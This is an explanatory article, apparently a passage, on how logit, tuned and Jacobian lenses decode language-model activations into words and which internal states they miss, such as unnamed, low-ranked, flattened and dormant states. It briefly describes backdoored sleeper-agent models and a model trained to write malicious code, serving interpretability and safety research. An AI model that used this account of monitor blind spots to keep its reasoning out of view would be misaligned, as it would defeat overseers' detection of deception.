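# Which internal states stay invisible to vocabulary-based decoders of model activations

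## How do vocabulary-based decoders turn activations into words?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To produce the next word, it computes many lists of numbers that nobody designed to be readable. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what these numbers represent. One of its least computationally demanding methods takes the numbers from the middle of the computation and converts them into words with the same machinery that produces the model's output. The result is a short ranked list of words for one point in the computation, such as *spider, legs, eight*.

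Safety researchers use vocabulary-based decoders to look for deception, hidden goals and unspoken suspicion of being tested. These decoders produce a list of words, and it is not obvious how such a list could express who did what to whom, a procedure, a rule of the form "if A, then B", or a quantity that has no name. Some plans may also be hard to express this way. Which states a decoder misses depends partly on how it works.

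### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are common words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed set of all these tokens. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2), and passes it through a stack of layers (48 in that model). Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately, and often retrieves stored facts. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds its result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from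 the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. A 48-layer model that reads a 100-token prompt produces 4,800 activations. The model computes new activations for every prompt, but its weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, stay the same after training.

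After the last layer, the model rescales the final activation to a standard size (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. These steps translate the final activation into words exactly, but the model has no such translation for activations from earlier layers, such as layer 20. Vocabulary-based decoders differ in how they translate those.

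### Three lenses

The logit lens treats the middle of the network as if it were the end. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), took activations from intermediate layers of GPT-2 and applied the unembedding matrix to them directly:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

The output made sense surprisingly often. Very early layers tended to give nonsense, the next layers gave guesses of roughly the right part of speech, and later layers gave better guesses. After "GPT-3, an aut", for instance, the middle layers gave "oreceptor" and the later ones gave the correct "oregressive".

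The lens was not guaranteed to produce readable words. As nostalgebraist pointed out, one can imagine a model that does exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors arbitrarily at each layer. All the information would still be there, but the lens would print gibberish. This is less likely in real transformers because each layer only adds to the stream, so the coordinates tend to stay the same, and because the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. nostalgebraist also warned that the lens shows only some of what is going on.

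On other models the logit lens does worse. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on BLOOM and the small OPT model its top word was often just the input token again, in more than half of the layers. Coordinates drift from layer to layer after all. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ (together, an affine map):

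$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lens's probabilities and those the model produces at the last layer. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The tuned lens matches the model's final probabilities clearly better than the logit lens does, and it has much less systematic bias towards certain tokens.

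The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also puts a matrix in front of the unembedding but gets it in another way. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, start from cause and effect: if this activation changed a little, how would the final activations change, at this position and at later ones? A Jacobian is the table of derivatives that holds the answer. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$-th number of the final activation for each unit of change in the $j$-th number of the intermediate one. The J-lens uses the average of many such tables:

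$$J_\ell = \underset{s\,\ge\,t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial\,h_{\text{last}}(s)}{\partial\,h_\ell(t)}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $h_{\text{last}}$ is the final activation. The average runs over the position $t$ of the intermediate activation, all positions $s$ from $t$ onward, and a thousand 128-token prompts drawn from text like that used in pretraining. On a single prompt, the derivative mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with how the concept is used in that context. Averaging over unrelated texts mostly removes the context-specific effects and leaves one matrix per layer, which researchers compute once and can then apply to any prompt.

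*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, notes that the logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that normalisation divides every token's score by the same positive number, so the J-lens ranks tokens by the inner product of the activation with a fixed direction for each token. Up to a learned rescaling, these directions are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues call them J-lens vectors, and they call the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors with non-negative weights the J-space.

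Layer numbers here are percentages of the model's depth. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main test model, J-lens lists are mostly noise until about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they tend to contain words for concepts the model is using, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token. The term "workspace layers" refers to the middle range.

### The spider prompt

When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens listed "spider" in the intermediate layers. That word is the natural step between the prompt and the answer, 8, but it occurs in neither.

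*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, repeats the exercise on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, using the shortened prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens gives "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers shown. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21, the spider concept tops the list from layer 22 to 24, and "legs" and "claws" follow at layer 25. Both lenses reveal the intermediate step, but it appears several layers earlier and ranks higher with the J-lens.

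The closest published example for the tuned lens is another two-step prompt, in which the hidden intermediate is Mars and the answer is red. On that prompt, the J-lens lists "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens lists "red" from layer 38 onward. This suggests that on the spider prompt the tuned lens would show a number, probably 8, through most of the network, with "spider" somewhere below it.

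A word in the list could be a by-product that plays no part in producing the answer. Two interventions test for this. In an ablation, the experimenter subtracts the activation's component along one direction and looks at what the model can no longer do. In a swap, the experimenter measures how much of each of two concepts' directions the activation contains, then exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else alone. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

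They repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts. The swap made the expected new answer rank first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of its depth. This makes it unlikely that the swap changes the answer directly because the "spider" direction contains a bit of "8". In a related set of swaps, the failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens. One explanation the paper offers is that the representation the model uses for such a concept does not align with any single token's vector.

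### Why the best predictor recovers the fewest intermediate steps

The tuned lens skips to the answer because it is trained to predict the model's final output, so it learns to use anything in an early activation that correlates with that output. By the middle of the Mars prompt, the activations already indicate that a colour is coming, so the lens does best by predicting a likely colour, whether or not the model has worked out the colour yet. The effect is cruder in the earliest layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that up to about layer 33 the learned matrix is practically the identity, and the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

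A derivative, by contrast, measures the effect of a very small change. Slightly strengthening the "spider" direction in a thousand unrelated texts makes the word "spider" more likely on average, but makes "eight" more likely only in the rare texts that contain a question about legs. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, argues that an infinitesimal change is too small to set off further processing, so the lens shows what the activation holds now rather than what the model will later compute from it.

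The contrast between the two lenses is less sharp than it sounds. By Stein's lemma, the average derivative of a function equals its best linear fit if the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and nothing else affects the output. Gurnee and colleagues, who use the lemma to motivate one of their extensions, note that neither condition holds exactly here. The difference between the lenses presumably comes partly from this and partly from the later tokens that the J-lens takes into account. According to the review, the later tokens account for much of it, because J-lens versions that count only the present token only slightly outperform the logit lens in the paper's tests.

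Those tests used six sets of prompts: two-step facts, word associations, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typing errors. The experimenters knew which intermediate concept the model ought to compute in each prompt, and they measured the highest rank it reached in each lens's list at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets the lens was applied at a position where the next token is a full stop or a line break, so decoding the next token reveals nothing useful. Interventions on the two-step prompts also favored the J-lens, since ablating its direction for a concept disturbed the model's output about twice as much as ablating the corresponding direction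 from either of the other lenses.

The order reverses when the lenses are scored on predicting the next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the J-lens is worst, behind even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. The paper presents this as an advantage, which seems right for anyone who wants to see intermediate steps, but it also means that the ranking of lenses can depend on the score used. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a self-described beginner reports that the J-lens lost to the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main score was next-token prediction, where the Anthropic paper found the same thing. The J-lens also lost on a second score, which covered up to five tokens ahead, and that result is harder to dismiss. Still, neither score tests whether a lens reveals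 a hidden intermediate step, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The J-lens has held up on a bigger open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, where the reviewers reproduced a number of the paper's findings with a lens averaged over only 25 prompts.

In another example, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a prompt whose completion has to evoke a sport without naming it, using phrases about a boot and a sphere. At a middle layer, the J-lens gives the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54. The logit lens, applied to the same activation, gives punctuation fragments at about 0.001, so someone using only that lens would have no reason to think the activation contained a sport.

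For all six prompt sets, the experimenters chose only intermediates that are single tokens. The scores therefore measure how well each lens reads concepts that have a name in the vocabulary, but not how well it reads the concepts that word lists leave out.

### Four ways to be invisible

Showing that a decoder misses a state requires other evidence that the state is there. Often the evidence is that the model does something it could not do without the information. Researchers can also examine the activations with probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read one chosen property, such as whether a sentence is true, from activations. Its success shows that the information is present but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions,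 called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers work out each feature's meaning afterwards from the texts in which it is active, so it does not need to match any token.

With such evidence in hand, a state can turn out to be missing from the word list for quite different reasons.

An internal state may be unnamed, meaning that no single token stands for it. In the J-lens, "prompt injection" (an instruction smuggled into a model's input) comes out as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. "Photosynthesis" comes out as "phot". Which states are unnamed depends on the tokenizer. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese phrases as single tokens, and the review reports a preliminary finding that one meaning "what does it mean" appears in the J-lens when Qwen reads an ambiguous sentence. The reviewer suspects that English-centred models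 have the same state but no single token for it.

A decoder can also miss a state when suitable tokens exist but score too low to make its list, which usually stops at about ten words. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage that had to continue in the past tense. The model continued it correctly, but "past" was not among the top lens tokens at any position in the passage. When they instead asked the model when the events took place, "past" appeared among the top tokens over the same text. A longer list can sometimes include such a word, but it also adds many irrelevant ones.

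A decoder can flatten a state by listing all its words but omitting how they relate. A reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" will guess that the spider has eight legs, but that guess relies on what the reader already knows about spiders. The list does not show which concepts belong together or what role each one has, which Gurnee and colleagues name as a limitation of treating the model's contents as a bag of concepts. A longer list does not help, and neither does a larger vocabulary if the new entries only name more separate concepts.

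Finally, a state may be dormant, meaning that it is stored in the weights but inactive on the current prompt. The standard example is the sleeper agent, a model that researchers have trained to behave well when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to carry out a harmful policy when it gives 2024. Barez and colleagues describe a simple linear detector that separates triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, which works because the trigger changes the activations. On a 2023 prompt, the harmful policy may leave nothing in the activations for any detector to find. Not every trained-in disposition is dormant, however. In a model trained to write malicious code, Gurnee and colleagues found "secretly" and "trick" in the J-lens at the start of its responses, even on prompts where its visible behaviour was unremarkable.

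## What does the mathematics of the readout exclude?

Vocabulary-based decoders multiply an activation by a matrix, and linear algebra settles what such a multiplication can lose. In GPT-2 Small, the decoder turns the 768 numbers of an activation into 50,257 scores. That gives 50,257 equations for 768 unknowns, so someone who had every score could normally solve for the activation. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, write down the solution for the final layer. They compute a fixed vector $s_v$ for each token $v$ from the unembedding matrix, such that

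$$\text{norm}(h_{\text{last}}) = \sum_v z_v\, s_v$$

where $z_v$ is the token's score. The full set of scores therefore contains the same information as the normalised activation, and any linear probe that works on one has an exact counterpart that works on the other.

The argument extends to the middle layers if the decoder's extra matrix is invertible. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes a related point about the J-lens, whose vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream and may span all of it. Normalisation certainly discards the vector's overall length. Most other losses are less complete. The decoder shrinks some directions until they hardly affect any score, and the person reading the output sees perhaps ten of the 50,257 words.

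### An example in three dimensions

In a small example, a model has an activation $h = (5, 1, z)$ and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. The model first divides the activation by its root mean square, $\sqrt{(5^2 + 1^2 + z^2)/3}$, the form of normalisation Llama models use. Token A's score is then the first coordinate of the result, and token B's score is the second. Neither score uses the third coordinate directly.

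| Third coordinate $z$ | Divisor | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 79% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 69% |
| 29 | 17 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 56% |

A ranks above B however large $z$ becomes, because both scores have the same divisor. But as $z$ grows, the gap between the scores shrinks and the probability of A falls towards one half. The third coordinate controls the model's confidence, which a ranked list does not show.

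The sign of $z$ has no effect on the readout, since $z = 7$ and $z = -7$ give identical probabilities. If a model stored the truth of a statement in that sign, the readout would be the same for true and false statements. This omission would be serious in a middle layer, because later layers could still use the third coordinate.

Now add a token C whose score is 0.01 times the third coordinate. With three tokens for three dimensions, the scores again determine the activation's direction, including the sign of $z$. But C scores 0.014 when $z = 7$ and −0.014 when $z = -7$, so it ranks last either way and the top two tokens are still A and B. Real vocabularies resemble this second version in that practically every direction affects the scores through the unembedding matrix, but some have very little effect.

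### What models keep in the faint directions

A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix ranks the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the matrix stretches them. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, applied it to the LLaMA 2 models and singled out the 5% of directions the matrix stretches least (256 of 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model). Cancedda calls these directions "dark" because the logit lens is likely to neglect them.

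The model depended heavily on these dark directions. When Cancedda filtered the output of the MLP in layer 3, predictions stayed poor until the filter let the last 5% of directions through. Many of the directions that the readout picks up more strongly mattered less. Deleting a quarter of all directions after layer 12, while keeping the dark ones, raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

Models turned out to use the dark directions to mark the first token as an "attention sink", rather than to track long-range features of the text, as was initially suspected. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them is relevant, and it puts the excess on the first token. The MLP in layer 3 marks that token with a very large, almost entirely dark vector. Filtering the first token alone did much more damage than swapping dark components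 between unrelated texts at all the other tokens.

Real models also have the confidence control shown in the worked example. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of the unembedding matrix drop almost to zero at about the 755th of 768, so the last dozen or so directions contribute almost nothing directly to the scores. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that a handful of last-layer "entropy neurons" write almost exclusively to these directions. They make the activation longer, so normalisation divides all the scores by a larger number. This spreads the probability over more tokens but mostly preserves their order.

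One of these neurons limits the model's confidence when a text repeats itself and the next word becomes easy to predict. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activity during the repetition at its average from the first time through the text, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how widely the probability is spread) fell by up to 70%. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

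Later work showed that disabling entropy neurons can change the ranking. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) disabled 12 of these neurons in the small model Phi-1.5 and gave it prompts that contradicted its stored knowledge, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". The intact model continued with "English" and the altered one with "Japanese". Such changes were rare. Among answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's stored knowledge, 2.5% switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.3% when the researchers disabled random neurons. Among answers that had come from stored knowledge, only 0.4% switched.

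*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find the same mechanism in Gemma 2 2B. Some of the autoencoder's features lie partly in the ten directions to which the unembedding matrix is least sensitive. Removing one pair of these features lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, and the effect shrank considerably when the researchers froze the normalisation. A word list for these features is less useful than no list, because the tokens they promote are typically uninterpretable and hardly appeared in the model's training data. Other features in the group barely affected entropy, and their function is still unknown.

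So far, researchers have found bookkeeping and confidence signals in the faint directions. These studies mostly measured effects on loss and entropy, so they are only weak evidence that models don't represent plans or beliefs there.

### How much the top scores retain

Cutting the list short causes a separate loss of information, which Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues measured in *What do your logits know?* (2026). They showed three vision-language models pictures of simple coloured objects and asked whether, for example, a blue sphere was present. The models had to answer in one word, so the answer itself carried a single bit. The researchers trained probes to recover other facts about the picture, first from the residual stream and then from larger and larger sets of final scores. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the colour of the object in question, compared with 12% for guessing.

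| What the probe sees | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 85% | 81% | 78% |
| Scores of two tokens ("yes" and "no") | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| All spellings of yes and no (about 10 to 13 tokens) | 36% | 41% | 29% |
| About 30 to 40 tokens | 84% | 78% | 60% |
| Twice as many | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| Only the top 20 scores of each answer (best version) | 48% | 56% | 36% |

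With several dozen scores, the probes recovered nearly everything about colour that they could recover from the residual stream. The question had often mentioned the colour, which helped, but the probes also recovered properties that the question left out. The last row is closer to what a word list offers, but even there the probe had exact numbers, whereas a person sees only which words ranked highest. The words that carry the colour information may also be unrelated to colour.

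Other objects in the picture were harder to recover. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on two of the four properties tested for background objects stayed at chance even with about 500 scores, but was 65% to 67% with the residual stream. Fedzechkina and colleagues also tried the scores that the tuned lens produces at intermediate layers, which almost always predicted the picture's properties significantly worse than the final scores did. The last-layer results therefore probably overstate what a lens could recover in the middle of the network, where safety researchers would use one.

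Sometimes the relevant words rank just below the tokens that the decoder displays. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) applies the logit lens to text embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarise a whole text. For one text on interpretability, the top six tokens from a Mistral model were a comma, "the", "in", "a", an opening bracket and "and". After the paper's filter altered the embedding, the list contained "hidden", "activation" and "lens".

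An alternative to the J-lens's ranked list is to approximate the activation by a point in the J-space, usually a sum of no more than 25 vectors. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, this typically gives a less redundant set of words than the top scores do. But because the vectors overlap, many different sums can produce the same activation, and the choice among them depends on the method.

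### What averaging cancels

Even in the complete set of scores, the J-lens may attach the wrong words to a direction or give it almost no weight. Its matrix is an average across contexts, so effects of opposite sign cancel. If a direction raises the score of "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero. The lens would show no effect, although the direction changes the score in every context.

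Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, split the lens's response to a direction $v$ of length 1 into three factors:

$$\|J_\ell\, v\| = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the direction's effect on the final activations. The other two lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, is high if the effect is much the same at every later token and low if it keeps changing. It should be high for the topic of a document and low for the part of speech of a word. Context coherence, $\rho_c$, measures how similar the effect is across different texts. In the yes-and-no example, $a$ is 1 and $\rho_c$ is 0, so the product is 0.

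They illustrate low context coherence with a prompt that announces "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process everything differently. Negation may also have low context coherence, since its effect on the output depends on what it negates. Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial prediction task, using an ideal statistical predictor and a toy transformer, and the theory correctly predicted which directions the lens would favour. No one has yet measured how much of a large model's content cancels in this way.

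They also prove, with a two-dimensional counterexample, that a direction favoured by the average can account for arbitrarily little or much of the variation among activations. The lens selects directions that affect the output consistently, and most of a model's activation may lie in other directions.

Squaring the effects before averaging would stop them from cancelling. *JLD* (2026) does this for an image encoder to find the directions that matter to its output. For a word decoder, however, squaring would remove the sign, which shows whether a direction makes a word more or less likely.

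Positions also contribute unevenly to the average. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured how strongly each position affects each later one and found that a small minority of position pairs dominates. Some of these pairs link nearby tokens, while others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, much of the text. When the researchers built the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects, it became significantly better at naming the correct intermediate concepts, because the remaining positions had mostly added noise.

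### What a linear approximation leaves out

Derivatives also miss effects that need two features at once. Let a token's score be the product $xy$, where the features $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, so the score is 1 only if both are present. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $y$, and the derivative with respect to $y$ is $x$. If each feature occurs in 1% of contexts, both average derivatives are 0.01. For an activation that contains both features, a lens built from these averages gives $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$, while the true score is 1.

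The estimate can have the wrong sign. *J-Comm* (2026), a paper on passing activations between language-model agents, gives an example that reduces to the function $f(r) = 2 + r - 2r^2$. Its slope is −3 at $r = 1$ and 5 at $r = -1$, so the average slope is 1. Based on that average, increasing $r$ from 1 to 1.2 should raise $f$ by 0.2, but $f$ falls by 0.68. Most of the error comes from the averaging, because the slope at $r = 1$ gives a fall of 0.6. Curvature accounts for the remaining 0.08 of the fall.

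No linear map can remove the error from curvature. Yan and colleagues estimated this error for Qwen3-8B and found that it grows with distance from the output, which may help explain why J-lens lists are so noisy in early layers. They also describe a second error, which arises because activations are not Gaussian and is also larger in early layers. Ostrow and colleagues think this non-Gaussianity undermines the Gaussian argument altogether, since a few numbers in a real activation can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

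Gu and colleagues tested linearity in two open models, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B. They deleted what one component had written to the residual stream, measured the change in the predicted token's score, and compared it with a linear estimate from the exact derivative in that context. For attention, the estimates correlated with the measured changes at 0.75 in SmolLM3 and 0.84 in OLMo3. The correlations were lower for MLPs, which often retrieve stored facts, at 0.63 and 0.71. A method without the linear approximation reached 0.88 and 0.90 for MLPs.

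Averaging does have one advantage over using the exact derivative for the current context. Gu and colleagues found that multiplying the exact derivative by the activation itself gives a number almost unrelated to the token's true score (correlations of 0.10 and 0.02). The product measures the effect of making the whole activation slightly longer, which normalisation largely undoes. The J-lens presumably avoids this problem because its matrix comes from other activations.

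### A limit on fixed directions

A more general result applies to any decoder that uses one fixed direction per token and layer, however anyone fits it. For a given activation, Gu and colleagues compute the direction that most quickly raises a token's score relative to the average score of all tokens. This direction varies with the context, because the remaining layers attend to earlier tokens. Let $\hat b_1, \dots, \hat b_m$ be the directions for one token at $m$ different activations and $r$ the decoder's fixed direction for it, all scaled to length 1. The cosine $r \cdot \hat b_i$ measures how well they agree: it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. With $\bar b$ as the average of the $\hat b_i$, the mean cosine is

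$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r\cdot \hat b_i \;=\; r\cdot \bar b \;\le\; \|\bar b\|, \qquad \|\bar b\|^2 = \frac{1}{m} + \left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)\kappa$$

Here $\kappa$, the coherence, is the mean cosine between pairs of different $\hat b_i$. With many activations, $1/m$ approaches zero and the limit approaches $\sqrt{\kappa}$. If a token's directions were the same in every context, $\kappa$ would be 1 and a fixed direction could be perfect. If they were perpendicular to one another, $\kappa$ would be 0 and every fixed direction would be useless on average.

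Halfway through the network, the limit on the cosine is 0.30 for SmolLM3 and 0.35 for OLMo3, and 0.35 corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees. After layer 16 of OLMo3's 32 layers, the logit lens's direction for a token is off by 75 degrees on average and the J-lens's by 77, so a better fitting procedure could improve them only slightly by this measure.

The proof is short and looks sound, but it holds the activations at earlier positions fixed and considers only the score of the next token. The limit applies to the average over many activations, so a lens may do much better in particular contexts. It also applies to directions, not to the resulting predictions, and Gu and colleagues point out that a lens trained on the model's output can still bring its predictions closer to that output. The J-lens deliberately averages out the context, which partly explains a poor match with the next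 token in any one context.

In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they replaced the activation at one position with a real activation from another position and measured how much the output changed. The distance between the two activations, measured through the J-lens, correlated only weakly with this change (0.28 and 0.24). Activations that look alike through the lens can thus have quite different effects on what the model does next.

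An alternative, LexFrame, sends the activation through the model's own remaining layers and restricts only the exchange between positions. LexFrame[0] cuts the activation off from earlier tokens and substitutes a typical attention output, estimated from ordinary text. LexFrame[1] allows one round of attention to the earlier tokens. At mid-depth, its directions reach a mean cosine of 0.97 in both models. Averaged over layers, the KL divergence between its predictions and the model's output is 0.16 and 0.15 nats, compared with 7.51 and 6.19 for the J-lens. For example, OLMo3 continues "A review of Boulter's performance in The" with "Guardian". At layer 16, LexFrame[1] gives that word, while the J-lens gives "Illustrated".

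These comparisons mostly favor methods that agree with the model's next token, which the J-lens is not designed to predict. LexFrame[1] carries out most of the remaining computation before it produces any words, so on the spider prompt it might show "eight" in layers where the J-lens still lists "spider". Each reading needs two passes through the remaining layers, which takes far more computation than one matrix multiplication, and the output is still a set of scores for single tokens.

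## How much of a model's processing never appears as words?

The mathematics of a readout shows which directions it can lose, but not how much of a real model's activations lies in them. To measure this, Gurnee and colleagues split the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into a part that a few words can account for and a remainder. The remainder makes up at least nine-tenths of the activation. But when they changed each part separately, the part accounted for by words usually had more influence on the model's output and conclusions.

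### The size of the J-space

The J-space contains only sums of a few J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. If $v_i$ is the J-lens vector of token $i$ in some layer, the J-space with room for $k$ vectors is

$$\mathcal{J}_k=\Big\{\sum_{i\in S} c_i\, v_i \;:\; c_i\ge 0,\; |S|\le k\Big\}$$

An activation's J-space component is the point in this set nearest to the activation. The remainder is perpendicular to that component, so the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the activation's squared length. Each part's share of the variance is its squared length divided by that total.

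Gurnee and colleagues counted the active vectors by adding them until the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction would have. They reached that point almost immediately in the first third of the layers, and after a median of about 25 vectors in the workspace layers. Those vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than the same number of random directions. For vectors that represented a single concept, the median J-space share of the variance was 6% to 7%. A component with 7% of the variance is still about a quarter as long as the whole vector, since $\sqrt{0.07}\approx 0.26$.

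A model can have fewer separate ideas than active vectors. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the J-lens's top 25 tokens at any given comma included only about six of the words read so far across all workspace layers, and one or two in a single layer. But when all 80 words on the list belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. The model seems to represent the category by activating many of its members.

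Gurnee and colleagues also passed the direction of each sparse autoencoder feature through the J-lens and used kurtosis to measure how sharply the scores peaked on a few tokens. A feature for numerical limits scored 20.9, and its top tokens were variants of the word "limit". Most features scored far lower. Examples include features that track the loop variable in a program that counts down (0.3), the first digit of a page range in an academic citation (0.5), and the section headers of academic papers (0.3). The top tokens for these three features were unrelated to what they track.

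Features with clearly peaked scores were most common in the workspace layers, where they made up about 15% of the dictionary. This figure excludes features that only promote the next token. It depends on the threshold for calling a score clearly peaked, and it counts a feature for citation digits the same as a feature for deception. Sparse autoencoders also sometimes merge representations that should be separate, as the paper acknowledges.

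### Properties the model uses without naming them

Missing citation digits matters little to someone looking for deception. It would be more serious if a model used a property that has a name, but the name was missing from the list or had no effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues found examples of both.

Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages, each in a language that the text never mentioned. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The researchers then swapped the true language's J-lens direction with another language's (for example, Spanish with French) at the tokens of the question.

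After the swap, the model labeled a Spanish passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it gave the country's old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the word lists about equally often in all four tasks, so its presence did not show whether the model was using it.

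This swap did not change the activations over the passage, so the model may have continued in Spanish by attending to them. A similar experiment on line length avoids this problem because its swap covered every position. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at about the right column, yet no numbers appeared near the top of the J-lens list at any position in the prompt. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break, which is unsurprising, since no such numbers ranked near the top of the list.

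When the researchers asked for the length of a line in the same passage, the model answered 46. Numbers now appeared in the list at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the model answered F. Numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote one, and the swap changed the answer to S, as in "sixty". Results were similar across eleven passages. The model can evidently use the count in another form and convert it to a number word when a question requires one.

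Gurnee and colleagues used a probe to show that information about a sentence's grammatical tense is outside the J-space. They built the probe by subtracting the average activation over present-tense sentences from the average over past-tense ones, then removed its 25 strongest J-lens components so that it could respond only to the remainder. A real past-tense sentence moved the probe by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. When they instead gave the model a present-tense sentence and told it to imagine the sentence was in the past tense, "past" rose by several standard deviations and the probe barely moved.

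The same contrast appeared for programming languages, parts of speech and capitalisation, although in some of these categories a real example also raised the property's name in the list. The model's output shows that it uses such information even when the lists rarely or never name it. In related tests, it continued a British text with "colour" and a plural clause with a plural verb. A reader of the lists would learn what the model was imagining but could miss these properties of the text itself.

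### Why a small part can have a large effect

Two other experiments suggest that word lists show more than a superficial part of the computation, contrary to what these results might imply. In both, Gurnee and colleagues found a concept's direction without using the J-lens, split it into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

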